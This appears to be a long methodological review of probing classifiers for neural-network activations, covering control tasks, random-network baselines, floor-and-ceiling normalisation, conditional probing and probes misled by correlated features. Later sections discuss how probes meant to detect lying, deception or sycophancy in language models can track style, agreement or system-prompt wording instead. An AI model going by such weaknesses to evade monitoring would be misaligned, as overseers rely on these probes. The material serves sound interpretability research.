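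The team thinks this happened because the task is too easy. Looking up each word's tag in a dictionary made from the training data already gives 86 percent accuracy in English, so context can improve accuracy only a little. They then tried dependency parsing, in which the probe has to recover the grammatical links of the whole sentence. In English, the hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for the one-hot code. BERT also scored higher in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi it scored 0.25 and fastText 0.27. So limiting the probe's power does not make a probing result meaningful when the word alone nearly determines the label.

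### The objection that the most accurate probe is best

All these methods penalise complex probes in some way. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that this is a mistake if the aim is to measure how much information an activation h holds about a concept z. The usual measure is the mutual information I(z; h), the number of bits by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about z. Their argument has four premises:

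1. The activation is a function of the input x, so h = f(x).
2. Applying a function cannot add information, so I(z; h) ≤ I(z; x). This is the data-processing inequality.
3. If different sentences always produce different activations, nothing is lost either, and I(z; h) = I(z; x).
4. A probe gives a lower bound on this information, because H(z) minus the probe's expected loss in bits is at most I(z; h), where H(z) is the uncertainty about z before seeing h.

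The fourth premise implies that the best probe is the one that predicts best, since a lower loss gives a tighter bound. Limiting the probe's power can only loosen the bound that an ideal training procedure would reach. With few examples, though, a smaller probe may predict new cases better, so the best probe isn't always the largest. The third premise has a more radical implication, which is that if every activation holds as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, we know the answer before training any probe. The paper calls the search for syntax in this sense "nonsensical".

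They propose to compare the activation h with a processed version of it, c(h), where c is a control function. For example, c can replace the activation of a word in context with a fixed vector for that word. The difference I(z; h) − I(z; c(h)) is the information that context adds. To estimate it, one trains a probe on each version and subtracts the loss on h from the loss on c(h). Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An Information Theoretic View on Selecting Linguistic Probes*, examined the error of this estimate, which comes from the gap between each probe's loss and the best possible loss. Suppose the losses are 0.2 bits per word on h and 0.5 on c(h), which gives an estimated gain of 0.3. If the best possible losses are 0.10 and 0.45, the true gain is 0.35. The error is the difference between the two gaps, so it is small when the gaps are similar. According to Belinkov, Zhu and Rudzicz found control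 functions and control tasks to be almost equivalent as criteria for choosing a probe, both in theory and in experiments.

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues accept the argument but draw the opposite lesson from it. If the most accurate probe measures only what the sentence contains, accuracy alone cannot be the right goal for someone who wants to learn about the network. What differs between activations is how much a reader with limited means can get out of them. This quantity has a definition of its own. Choose a family V of allowed probes, such as all linear ones, and let H_V(z | h) be the lowest expected loss that any probe in V can reach. The usable information is

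I_V(h → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | h)

where H_V(z) is the lowest loss without access to h.

The data-processing inequality does not hold for usable information. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are two random bits, and z is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The pair (x₁, x₂) determines z completely, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But a linear probe can do no better than give each value of z a probability of one half, so the information usable by linear probes is zero. Now suppose a network layer computes h = (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂). Since z = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, a linear probe can predict z as confidently as we like, and the usable information rises to 1 bit. The layer has added no mutual information, but it has done computation that a later layer of limited power would otherwise have to do, and probing can detect this.

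Voita and Titov use code length to apply the same idea without a sharp limit on the probe family. A short code requires both high mutual information and a probe that is easy to learn or describe.

This reply makes every result relative to V. A statement such as "layer 12 encodes the subject's grammatical number" needs the qualifier "for linear probes", and a family with no limits brings back the original objection. The best reason for choosing a family is an argument about what information the network's later layers can use. Linear probes are a plausible choice because these layers begin by applying weight matrices to the activation. But the layers also contain non-linear steps, so they may still be able to use a concept that no linear probe can find.

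### Control tasks in recent work

The original control tasks randomise labels by word, and Belinkov noted that it was unclear how to extend them to properties of whole sentences. Recent studies do so by randomising labels by some other feature that a probe could use as a lookup key. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural from the last activation of a sentence opening. In their control task, the random label depends only on the opening's last token.

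For other data, the key is most likely a position in the text. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, recorded activations while two language models reasoned step by step. They copied each activation into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and checked whether the answer was correct. A linear probe predicted this outcome from the activation alone, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.80 for Qwen-2.5-7B over 25 tasks. But copying activations from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often than copying later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting each activation's position.

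Two controls measure how well a probe can do from position alone. The origin control gives all activations at a position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the position. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so each position keeps its true success rate and a probe can do no better than predict that rate. On Llama, the average AUROC was 0.62 for the origin control and 0.55 for the within-position control, compared with 0.84 for the real probe.

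The difference between the controls matters on individual tasks. When Qwen had to keep track of three shuffled objects, the real probe scored 0.80, the origin control about 0.71 and the within-position control about 0.53. The true success rates at the different positions allowed a score of only about 0.53, so position did not account for most of the real probe's success. The origin control overstates the role of position here because it measures how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels for positions, and the real labels were not arbitrary. The clearest failure was a task about judging causes, on which Qwen's probe scored 0.52, slightly below the origin control.

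Wang and colleagues show that selectivity can be negative even when a probe detects something real. They trained linear probes for 12 concepts on two Pythia models at 19 points during training. Selectivity was negative at every point for two of the concepts: a word's distance from the word it depends on, and its depth in the grammatical tree. Word identity is easy to read from the activations, so a linear probe learned random labels for words more easily than real labels that depend on the rest of the sentence. Selectivity for both concepts still rose steadily during training, as one would expect if the models were learning something about syntax. In such a case, one can infer little from a negative value about whether the concept is present, and the change during training is more informative.

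Selectivity can also be too high. When Wang and colleagues trained probes to predict statistics about sequences of up to three tokens, they put different sequences in the training and test sets. This made the control labels impossible to predict on the test set, and the control probe's R² (the share of variation it explains) was negative, meaning that it did worse than always guessing the average. Subtracting a negative control score makes selectivity higher than the real score. For example, a real score of 0.60 and a control score of −0.10 give a selectivity of 0.70. Researchers should therefore report both scores along with the difference.

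Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, go further and argue that their probes needed no control task. They trained linear probes to predict how often a given letter occurs in a word. No test word appeared in training, so memorised counts could not help. They add that a token's identity does not reveal its spelling, and that a linear probe has little capacity to memorise.

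The argument works for whole words. Random labels for words cannot carry over to new words, so a standard control task would have been uninformative. The argument is weaker for parts of words. In one experiment, the probe read the activation at the last token of a word, and only whole words had to differ between training and test. If "ness" is a token, it can end words in both sets, and the probe could learn that such words contain at least two s's without finding a count in the activation. A control task with one random label for each final token would measure how easily the probe can exploit such endings. The experiment on single tokens doesn't have this problem, because its training and test sets had different tokens.

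## Comparing a probe's score with untrained networks and with the input itself

Even a probe that memorises little can score well for a reason unrelated to what the network learned, because the concept may be easy to read from the input, and any network, trained or not, passes on much of its input. Researchers often compare a probe's score with chance, meaning the score from random guessing or from always naming the most common class. A probe would score at chance if the activations carried no information about the concept, but real activations almost always carry some.

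*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) used linear probes on a network trained to build molecules step by step, and on an untrained copy with random weights. For drug-likeness, the probes scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained one. For every other property tested, the untrained network came within 0.036 of the trained one or did slightly better. Yet only the trained network could generate good molecules that chemists could make, so training had clearly changed it. The probes did not detect that change, so their scores were not evidence that the network had learned chemistry.

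Randomly initialising a language model gives each token its own random vector. Each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, so much of that vector survives to the last layer. A probe only has to learn from its labelled examples which vectors go with which labels, so it doesn't matter that the vectors are arbitrary. This is how a probe on Ray Choudhury and Kalra's random copy of BERT could tag so many words correctly.

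The comparison needs more than one untrained network, because scores vary between random networks. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) reports probe scores for networks that process recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Two random draws of the same network differed by 0.030 on average, and in the most extreme case they scored 0.857 and 0.741. A pretrained network with a score of 0.80 would look worse than the first of those draws and better than the second.

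### A test against a hundred random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because they tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. Probing can go wrong in a similar way. A probe on a BERT model with random weights predicted the sentiment of film-review sentences better than chance.

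The test works as follows:

1. Train the probe on the trained network's activations and record its cross-validated score, T_obs.
2. Draw new random weights for a network with the same architecture.
3. Run the same pipeline on this network, with the same inputs, labels and type of probe, and record the score T_null.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B random networks. The study used B = 100.
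5. Compute the p-value:

p = (1 + number of random networks with T_null ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1)

If the probe scores at least as high on 3 of the 100 random networks as on the trained one, p is 4/101, or 0.040. If it does so on none of them, p is 1/101, or 0.0099, the lowest value possible with 100 networks. The numerator and denominator each include an extra 1 because the trained network counts as one of the draws. If training made no difference to the probe's score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any of the 101 ranks, so p would be 0.05 or less at most 5 percent of the time.

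Testing every layer requires a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so in a 12-layer network each layer's p-value must be at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. That takes at least 239 random networks. An alternative that needs fewer is to pick the best layer in every network, including the random ones, and compare only those best scores.

The team applied the test to three probing tasks. For the first, they trained linear probes to predict the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from film reviews, using BERT's activations averaged over each sentence. The probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but at no layer could their scores be distinguished from those of probes on the random networks. An average over a random network's activations still reflects which words the sentence contains, and this was apparently enough to predict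 sentiment about as well. We can't conclude that BERT lacks a representation of sentiment, since its lead over the random networks grew towards the later layers, and a larger sample might have separated them.

The second task was part-of-speech tagging on 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers scored significantly above the random networks, and the margin was much smaller than their margin over always guessing the most common tag. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and random layers preserve it.

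In the third task, the probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M. The team kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and random layers reduced it to about 0.38. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, but by the end of the network the difference was about 25 times the spread of the random scores. This is strong evidence that training gave the layers some spatial information, but not that they hold much more than the embeddings do.

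The conclusion depends on what the researcher randomises. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the layers above them shows what the trained layers add, while randomising the whole network shows the effect of all the training. Shuffling the labels gives a permutation test, which only shows whether the activations predict the labels at all. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists random rotations of the activations. These suit claims about single neurons but would be useless for testing a linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives the same score.

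Fully random networks are also easy to beat. Training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, which helps a probe generalise from the words it was trained on to new ones. The trained network can therefore score higher even if no layer computes the concept from the sentence. To rule this out, researchers need to know how well a probe can predict the concept from simple features of the input.

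### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposed to read every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the best score that a stated set of simple inputs O can give, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input I can give. For a numerical target T, they are

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Here Var(T | O) is the variance of T that remains once O is known, so the floor is the R² of the best possible predictor that uses only O. The difference between ceiling and floor is the headroom. Because the network computes its activations from I, no probe can beat the true ceiling, except by chance on a finite test set. A probe can score below the floor, but then its score is no evidence that the activation holds anything about T beyond what O gives. The normalised score is the share of the headroom that the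 probe recovers:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to scGPT, a network trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. These measurements count each gene's RNA molecules in each cell. The counts vary partly because the cells differ biologically and partly because some cells are measured more thoroughly, or at greater sequencing depth, than others. The target, a measure of how precise a gene's counts are, depends on both. The floor used sequencing depth alone, so the headroom is what the biological variation adds.

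| Dataset | Probe | Floor | Ceiling | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10k human | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| 20k donors | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| 40k lung | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 40k breast | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.28 |

The probe on scGPT recovers nearly the same share of the headroom above depth alone on both datasets. Judged by raw score, scGPT seems to represent the target much better on the first dataset (0.81) than on the second (0.57). Depth alone gives 0.60 on the first, so the probe recovers (0.81 − 0.60) / (0.97 − 0.60) = 0.57 of the headroom. On the second, depth alone gives 0.13, so the probe recovers (0.57 − 0.13) / (0.97 − 0.13) = 0.52.

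### What the floors do to published claims

Garg also calculated floors for well-known probes of language models, using only the text that the models had received. For each probe, Garg trained a classifier or regression on counts of short sequences of letters or words in the probe's own training examples. The floor therefore measures how much can be learned from wording or spelling without any prior knowledge of the world. Nobody can calculate the ceiling for such tasks, so Garg set it to 1, which can only lower a positive normalised score. For probes that read the board from a network trained on Othello games, 1 is the exact ceiling because the moves determine the board.

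In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on Llama-2 models to predict coordinates from the names of places, and dates from the names of people, works and headlines. They took the high scores as evidence that the models had learned basic ingredients of a world model. The table compares their scores for the 7- and 70-billion-parameter models with Garg's spelling floors.

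| Target | Floor | Probe, 7B | Probe, 70B | Normalised, 7B | Normalised, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
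| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

A name's spelling can reveal a lot about a place's location, for instance when the name includes the state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". The probes still scored far above the floor for the world and the US, but for New York City the smaller model scored below the floor and the larger one fell within the floor's 95 percent confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that large enough models might form detailed maps of individual cities, but the larger model's better score could also come from making better use of borough names and street numbers.

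Gurnee and Tegmark had raised the related concern that a probe could build a map that the model lacks. If the model records only which country a place is in, the probe can learn each country's position from the labels. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left one country out of a probe's training data and tested the probe on that country. For each tested place, their error measure is the share of places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own prediction is, so random predictions give 0.5. For Llama-2-7B, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.170 when the country was left out. For boroughs of New York, it rose from 0.331 to 0.473, almost to chance, which agrees with Garg's result.

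A stronger baseline also weakens the worldwide claim. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, replaced Llama-2's activations with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words it tends to occur with. Probes on the average vector of the words in a name reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for the year a historical figure died. The language models did considerably better, but mostly by putting places in the right country and people in the right century. All the methods ordered items poorly within a country or century.

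Barenholtz then used vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which can tell apart places or people with the same name. These vectors predicted coordinates as well as Pythia-2.8B did, and year of death as well as Llama-2-7B did. But they contain knowledge from a large body of text, so this comparison tests something different from the spelling floor. The language models clearly learned where many places are, but their probe scores don't show that they store this as a map, because fixed associations between words and entries allow similar predictions.

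The second claim came from Marks and Tegmark (2023), who reported that language models represent the truth of a statement along a linear direction, and that a probe trained on one set of statements can work on another. When Garg trained and tested on the same dataset, the floor was near chance for most datasets but reached 0.97 to 0.99 for comparisons of numbers. In "Ninety-two is larger than fifty-five", the first word suggests that the statement is true, so a high probe score on such statements is weak evidence that the model represents truth.

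The results across datasets are much stronger evidence. When Garg trained the floor on number comparisons and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translations, its accuracy was 0.49. The published probes reached 0.97 on the same transfer, for a normalised score of 0.94. Wording can't explain this result, because the wording cues in one dataset are useless in the other.

Sometimes the cues reverse between training and testing. A floor trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than" had an accuracy of 0.00, because the same first word now goes with the opposite label. Normalising makes no sense when the floor is below chance, so Garg compared the raw scores. The published probe scored 0.55 on Llama-2-70B but 0.07 on Llama-2-13B, so on the smaller model it had probably learned something that reverses in the same way.

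The third claim was that chatbots build a model of their user. Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama-2-Chat to read four attributes of the user from a conversation:

| Attribute | Floor | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 |

All four probes scored within the 95 percent confidence interval of the floor. The headroom is so small that differences of one or two points produce normalised scores ranging from −0.24 for education to 0.27 for gender, so the raw comparison is more useful. The text predicts the attributes so well because language models wrote the conversations while playing users with a given attribute. When Garg trained the floor on conversations from one of these models and tested it on those from the other, it fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so some of the cues came from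 the model's writing style. The published accuracies don't show whether Llama-2-Chat models its users. Testing that would require conversations that don't reveal the attribute.

Probes for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, have a similar problem. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a classifier based on weighted word counts came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the activation probe for a Gemma model, and within 0.03 to 0.08 for a Llama model. Differences this small could arise because word counts capture text crudely, even if the model doesn't represent sycophancy itself.

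### Adding the activation to the baseline

Subtracting a floor from a probe's score can undervalue an activation that has lost some of the simple information. Suppose 80 percent of words have only one possible part of speech. A probe that sees only the word gets these right and half of the others, for an accuracy of 90 percent. Suppose also that a layer encodes the part of speech only for the ambiguous words. A probe on that layer gets those right but has to guess the rest, so it may score 45 percent. Subtracting the 90 percent floor gives −45 points, even though the layer encodes the part of speech in every case where the word alone doesn't determine it.

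Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solved this by giving the probe both sources at once. With B for the baseline, such as a word's embedding, and h for the activation, they train one probe on [B; h], the two vectors joined end to end, and another on [B; 0], where zeros replace the activation. The result is

gain = score on [B; h] − score on [B; 0]

In the example, the first probe can get every word right, so the gain is 10 points. The control functions that Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues proposed amount to the simple subtraction, so they have the same weakness.

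Conditional probing helped with a question Hewitt and Liang had left open, which was whether the first or second contextual layer of ELMo better represents parts of speech. Simple subtraction gave the first layer 0.20 bits of usable information beyond the embeddings and the second 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halves the first layer's lead. In RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, simple subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the deeper layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already present in the embeddings fades. The two methods agreed for sentiment and named entities.

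Garg's normalised score can undervalue an activation for the same reason. A conditional version of the score uses the probe on O and h together instead of the probe on h alone. With ideal predictors, this version is never lower than the original, and the difference between them is the information in O that the activation has lost.

### When the data change

Conditional probing has a floor but no ceiling, which can mislead when the data change. Garg showed this with small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies of the same effect. For each study, the model receives an estimate and its sampling variance σ², which measures the chance error. The true effect also differs between studies, with a variance τ² that the model isn't given and must infer from the scatter of the estimates. The probe's target was the logarithm of the total precision, the sum of 1/(σ² + τ²) over all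 studies. The floor was the score achievable from the sampling variances alone, and the ceiling was the score achievable from the variances and estimates together. Garg simulated the data, so both could be calculated exactly.

Garg then switched to data in which sampling variance dominated:

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
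| Normalised score | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The activations still held about the same share of what the input revealed, even though the raw score fell by more than a third. In conditional probing with linear probes, the gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. Without the headroom figures, the drops in raw score and gain could suggest that the model's representation had broken down.

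Headroom can shrink if the target stops depending on the hidden quantity, because the simple inputs are then enough to predict the target and the floor rises. It can also shrink because the ceiling falls when the input stops revealing the hidden quantity. In this experiment, most of the loss came from a lower ceiling, because noisier estimates make τ² harder to infer. The model's own predictions also got worse, and its error rose from within 3 percent of that of an ideal estimator that knows τ² to between 2.1 and 2.6 times that estimator's error. Some of that increase was unavoidable, but a stable normalised score does not show that the model used its representation well on the new data.

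### Errors in the reference points

Outside simulations, researchers have to estimate the floor and the ceiling, and setting either too low makes the probe look better. A floor is too low if its classifier is too simple or has too few training examples. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a text classifier for toxicity had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. With a ceiling of 1, a probe that scored 0.95 would recover 70 percent of the headroom above the first floor but only 48 percent above the second. The same study found a wider gap for sentiment, where the text classifier scored 0.83 and a probe scored 0.97, so the probe would still beat a moderately better floor.

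Garg's simulated studies show how a low ceiling raises the share of the headroom that a probe appears to recover. Linear predictors put the ceiling at 0.63, so a linear probe that scored 0.60 recovered about 95 percent of the headroom. Against the exact ceiling of 0.82, the same score would be only 73 percent. The 95 percent figure fairly describes how much of the linearly readable information the activations hold, but it overstates how much of all the available information a linear probe can find in them.

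The floor also depends on which inputs the researcher counts as simple. Garg recommends choosing these inputs before looking at the probe's score and, where several choices are reasonable, reporting a series of floors from the least detailed inputs to the most detailed. Garg used four such floors when probing a network trained on molecules for the energy of one electron orbital. The least detailed inputs were only the molecule's atoms and charge, and the most detailed also included its shape, polarity and other physical properties. The floor rose from 0.46 to 0.50 and the normalised score fell from 0.86 to 0.82, so the choice made little difference in that case.

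## Testing whether the probe follows the concept or a correlated feature

A probe may score above its baseline without having found the concept. For example, a language model may represent both whether a statement is true and whether people commonly believe it. The two usually agree, so a probe meant to find truth may follow common belief instead. Comparing the probe with a word-count classifier won't reveal this.

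Suppose that common belief agrees with truth for 95 percent of the statements in a dataset, and that a probe can read common belief from the activations without error. The best direction for truth is right 90 percent of the time. Training then tends to produce a probe that follows common belief, because common belief predicts the labels best. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a probe that follows each feature.

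| Test statements | Probe that follows truth | Probe that follows common belief |
|---|---|---|
| Held out from the same dataset | 90 | 95 |
| Truth and belief unrelated | 90 | 50 |
| Truth and belief always disagree | 90 | 0 |

Giving the probe both readings doesn't help. If their errors are independent, the readings disagree on 140 of every 1,000 statements in the dataset. The belief reading is correct on 95 of these and the truth direction on 45, so the best rule based on two yes-or-no readings always follows the belief reading. More data from the same source favors the same rule, as does choosing the layer or the penalty by validation accuracy.

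The dataset contains the evidence to catch the mistake. Truth and common belief disagree on about 50 of the 1,000 held-out statements. The probe that follows belief gets all of them wrong, while the one that follows truth gets about 45 right. But a researcher has to suspect that a probe is following common belief to know which 50 statements to check.

### Which feature a probe prefers

A correlated feature can also win when it predicts the labels less well than the concept does, if it has a larger scale. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, trace this to the preference for small weights. If the two classes lie at +1 and −1 along one direction, a probe needs a weight of 1 to produce scores of +1 and −1. If they lie at +5 and −5, a weight of 0.2 is enough, and the ridge penalty is 25 times smaller. In general,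 the penalty is proportional to

‖w‖² = Σ v_k² / s_k²

where s_k² is the variance of the activations along their k-th principal component, and v_k is the standard deviation of that component's contribution to the probe's score. Principal components are directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Relying on a high-variance component is therefore cheap. Gradient descent without a penalty has the same preference when the training data are separable, because it converges towards the separating direction with the smallest weights.

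Holstege and colleagues simulated 1,000 training examples in which the concept separated the classes almost perfectly. A correlated feature with five times the scale matched the label in 90 percent of them. The probe still relied on the correlated feature, and it used random noise dimensions to memorise the exceptions. Its accuracy on data without the correlation fell as the number of noise dimensions grew.

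Whitening removes this preference by transforming the activations so that every direction has the same variance. In the simulation, it brought accuracy close to 100 percent when there were fewer noise dimensions than examples, and it still helped a lot when there were more. For large samples with more noise dimensions than examples, and with both features on the same scale, the team's formula gives a coefficient of about 0.97 for the concept and about 0.02 for the correlated feature. Whitening also inflates directions along which the activations barely vary, so the team used an estimator that limits this. Whitening would not fix the truth probe in the opening example, where common belief really is the better predictor.

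Experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, tested which of two text features a probe follows when the features are correlated in the training data. In one case, the training data contained only Spanish code and English prose, and the test data only Spanish prose and English code, so the probe's answers showed whether it had learned the language or the type of text. The experiments covered 663 pairs drawn from 37 features. A single number, called feature strength, was fitted for each feature. The difference between two features' strengths correctly predicted which one the probe would follow in 96.5 percent of the pairs left out of the fit.

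For probes, a feature's strength closely matched how far it moved the average activation, as expected from the argument about variance. Language was among the strongest features, and lying and sycophancy were among the weakest. A probe for lying is therefore likely to follow almost any other difference between honest and dishonest examples, such as style. Adding an instruction that named the desired feature barely changed what the probe learned.

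### Negated statements

Researchers ran into this problem early with truth probes. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on true and false statements about several subjects and found that the probes worked on a subject left out of training. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30B and added negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives accuracy in percent for scientific facts.

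| Layer | Original facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with other negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Fourth from last | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Eighth from last | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would be right about half the time, and the probes in the third column did worse. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in simple affirmative statements. Wording alone can produce a similar reversal. Garg's text classifier scored 0.35 on negated statements about cities after training on the affirmative ones.

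The last column is weaker evidence because the training data for those probes included the affirmative version of each negated fact in the test, along with 550 negated statements about companies. A probe that had memorised the content of "The earth orbits the sun" as true would classify its negation as true too.

A model may have a general representation of truth even when a probe scores below chance. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) cites Bürger and colleagues (2024), who use a two-dimensional truth subspace to explain why probes fail on negated statements. Suppose true statements lie at +1 along a direction g and false ones at −1, whether or not they are negated. Along a second direction p, true affirmative statements lie at +2 and false ones at −2, but negation reverses these signs. A probe trained on the class averages of affirmative statements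 learns w = g + 2p. It gives a true negated statement a score of 1 − 4 = −3 and classifies it as false. If the training data has equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the contributions along p cancel and the probe learns g.

Testing on negations requires true and false examples of both affirmative and negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann also tried contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels so that its probabilities for a statement and its negation are far apart and sum to one. In the last layer, their probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035. It met the training objective by detecting negation, and its accuracy for truth was only 55.2 percent. A paraphrase test is also useful because it changes the wording but keeps the truth value, so the probe's score should stay the same.

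A probe that passes both tests could still be following one of many properties other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list examples such as "true and commonly believed" and "true and easily verified online". Researchers need statements they can label with confidence, and for those statements, such properties coincide with truth.

### Crossing the concept with a correlated feature

If a researcher can label the suspected feature, the clearest test is to collect examples of all four combinations of concept and feature, each present or absent. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, did this for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct, because such probes might instead follow whether the model judges its answer correct. Lu sampled eight answers per question from four language models, on mathematics and films, and asked each model in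 a separate prompt whether its answer was right. Lu kept only confident judgements and recorded the activations at the end of each answer, before the judgement prompt.

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | A | B |
| Answer wrong | C | D |

With μ for the average activation in each cell, the directions for correctness and self-judgement are

w_correct = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2

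w_judgement = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2

The directions for correctness and self-judgement add up to μ_A − μ_D, the direction found by comparing endorsed correct answers with rejected wrong ones. That comparison can't separate the two properties, but comparing rejected correct answers (cell B) with endorsed wrong ones (cell C) can. A probe for correctness should score B higher, while a probe for self-judgement should score C higher.

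Lu first trained probes only on correctness labels from one subject and tested them on the other. In all eight comparisons, the probes tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected, with an AUROC of 0.567 to 0.874 for this ordering. The self-judgement direction also transferred in every comparison, with an AUROC of 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction had an AUROC of 0.167 to 0.441 for correctness, so even after the two directions were separated, it tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected correct ones.

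These results cover only questions that a model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes incorrectly, and only directions computed from class averages, so a different probe might still detect correctness. But they show that successful transfer to a new subject does not establish what a probe has found, because the correlated feature can transfer too.

Training data can also cross the concept with the correlated feature. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes for sycophancy on replies to users who state a belief. A probe could simply detect agreement, so 29 percent of their non-sycophantic examples are replies that agree with a user who is right. An agreement detector would get all of these wrong, but with balanced classes it would still reach 85.5 percent accuracy, because it would correctly classify all the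 sycophantic replies and the other 71 percent of the non-sycophantic ones. Accuracy on replies that agree with a user who is right is therefore worth reporting separately.

For deception, they paired system prompts that call the assistant honest or deceptive with the same unfinished factual statement, and read activations only from that statement. The probed words are therefore identical, but their activations may still reflect the system prompt, so a probe could detect the word "deceptive" in the prompt rather than an intention to deceive.

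### Inspecting what the direction responds to

Researchers can't cross a concept with features they haven't thought of, so they also need to look at what a probe responds to. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, examined linear probes for 148 kinds of object in ResNet50, an image-recognition network. They trained each probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. For each one they also built a deliberately wrong probe:

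1. Train an ordinary probe, for example for horses.
2. Collect 50 images without a horse that this probe classifies as containing one.
3. Train a second probe to tell these images from the ordinary images without horses.
4. Test both probes on new images with and without horses.

The second probe never saw a horse in training, but probes trained this way averaged 74 percent accuracy, compared with 81 percent for the ordinary ones. Accuracy therefore couldn't show how much of the concept the ordinary probe had learned. The directions found by the two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for sinks and toilets. The false positives probably included animals that look like horses as well as empty pastures, so some of this overlap may reflect parts of the concept.

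The team then mapped how much each location in an image contributed to a probe's score. These maps are exact because a linear probe's score is the sum of those contributions plus a constant. The car probe responded to roads and other surroundings, and the building probe often responded to an upper corner of the image, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. Synthetic images optimised to raise the probes' scores also showed roads for cars and grass for horses.

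When the team replaced the backgrounds with random images, the ordinary probe's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 55.1 percent. Part of the drop may come from the unnatural composite images. But a probe trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63.3 to 59.0 percent, so the ordinary probe must have depended heavily on backgrounds. Anyone choosing between the two by accuracy on the original images would have picked the ordinary probe, even though it was worse at finding the object.

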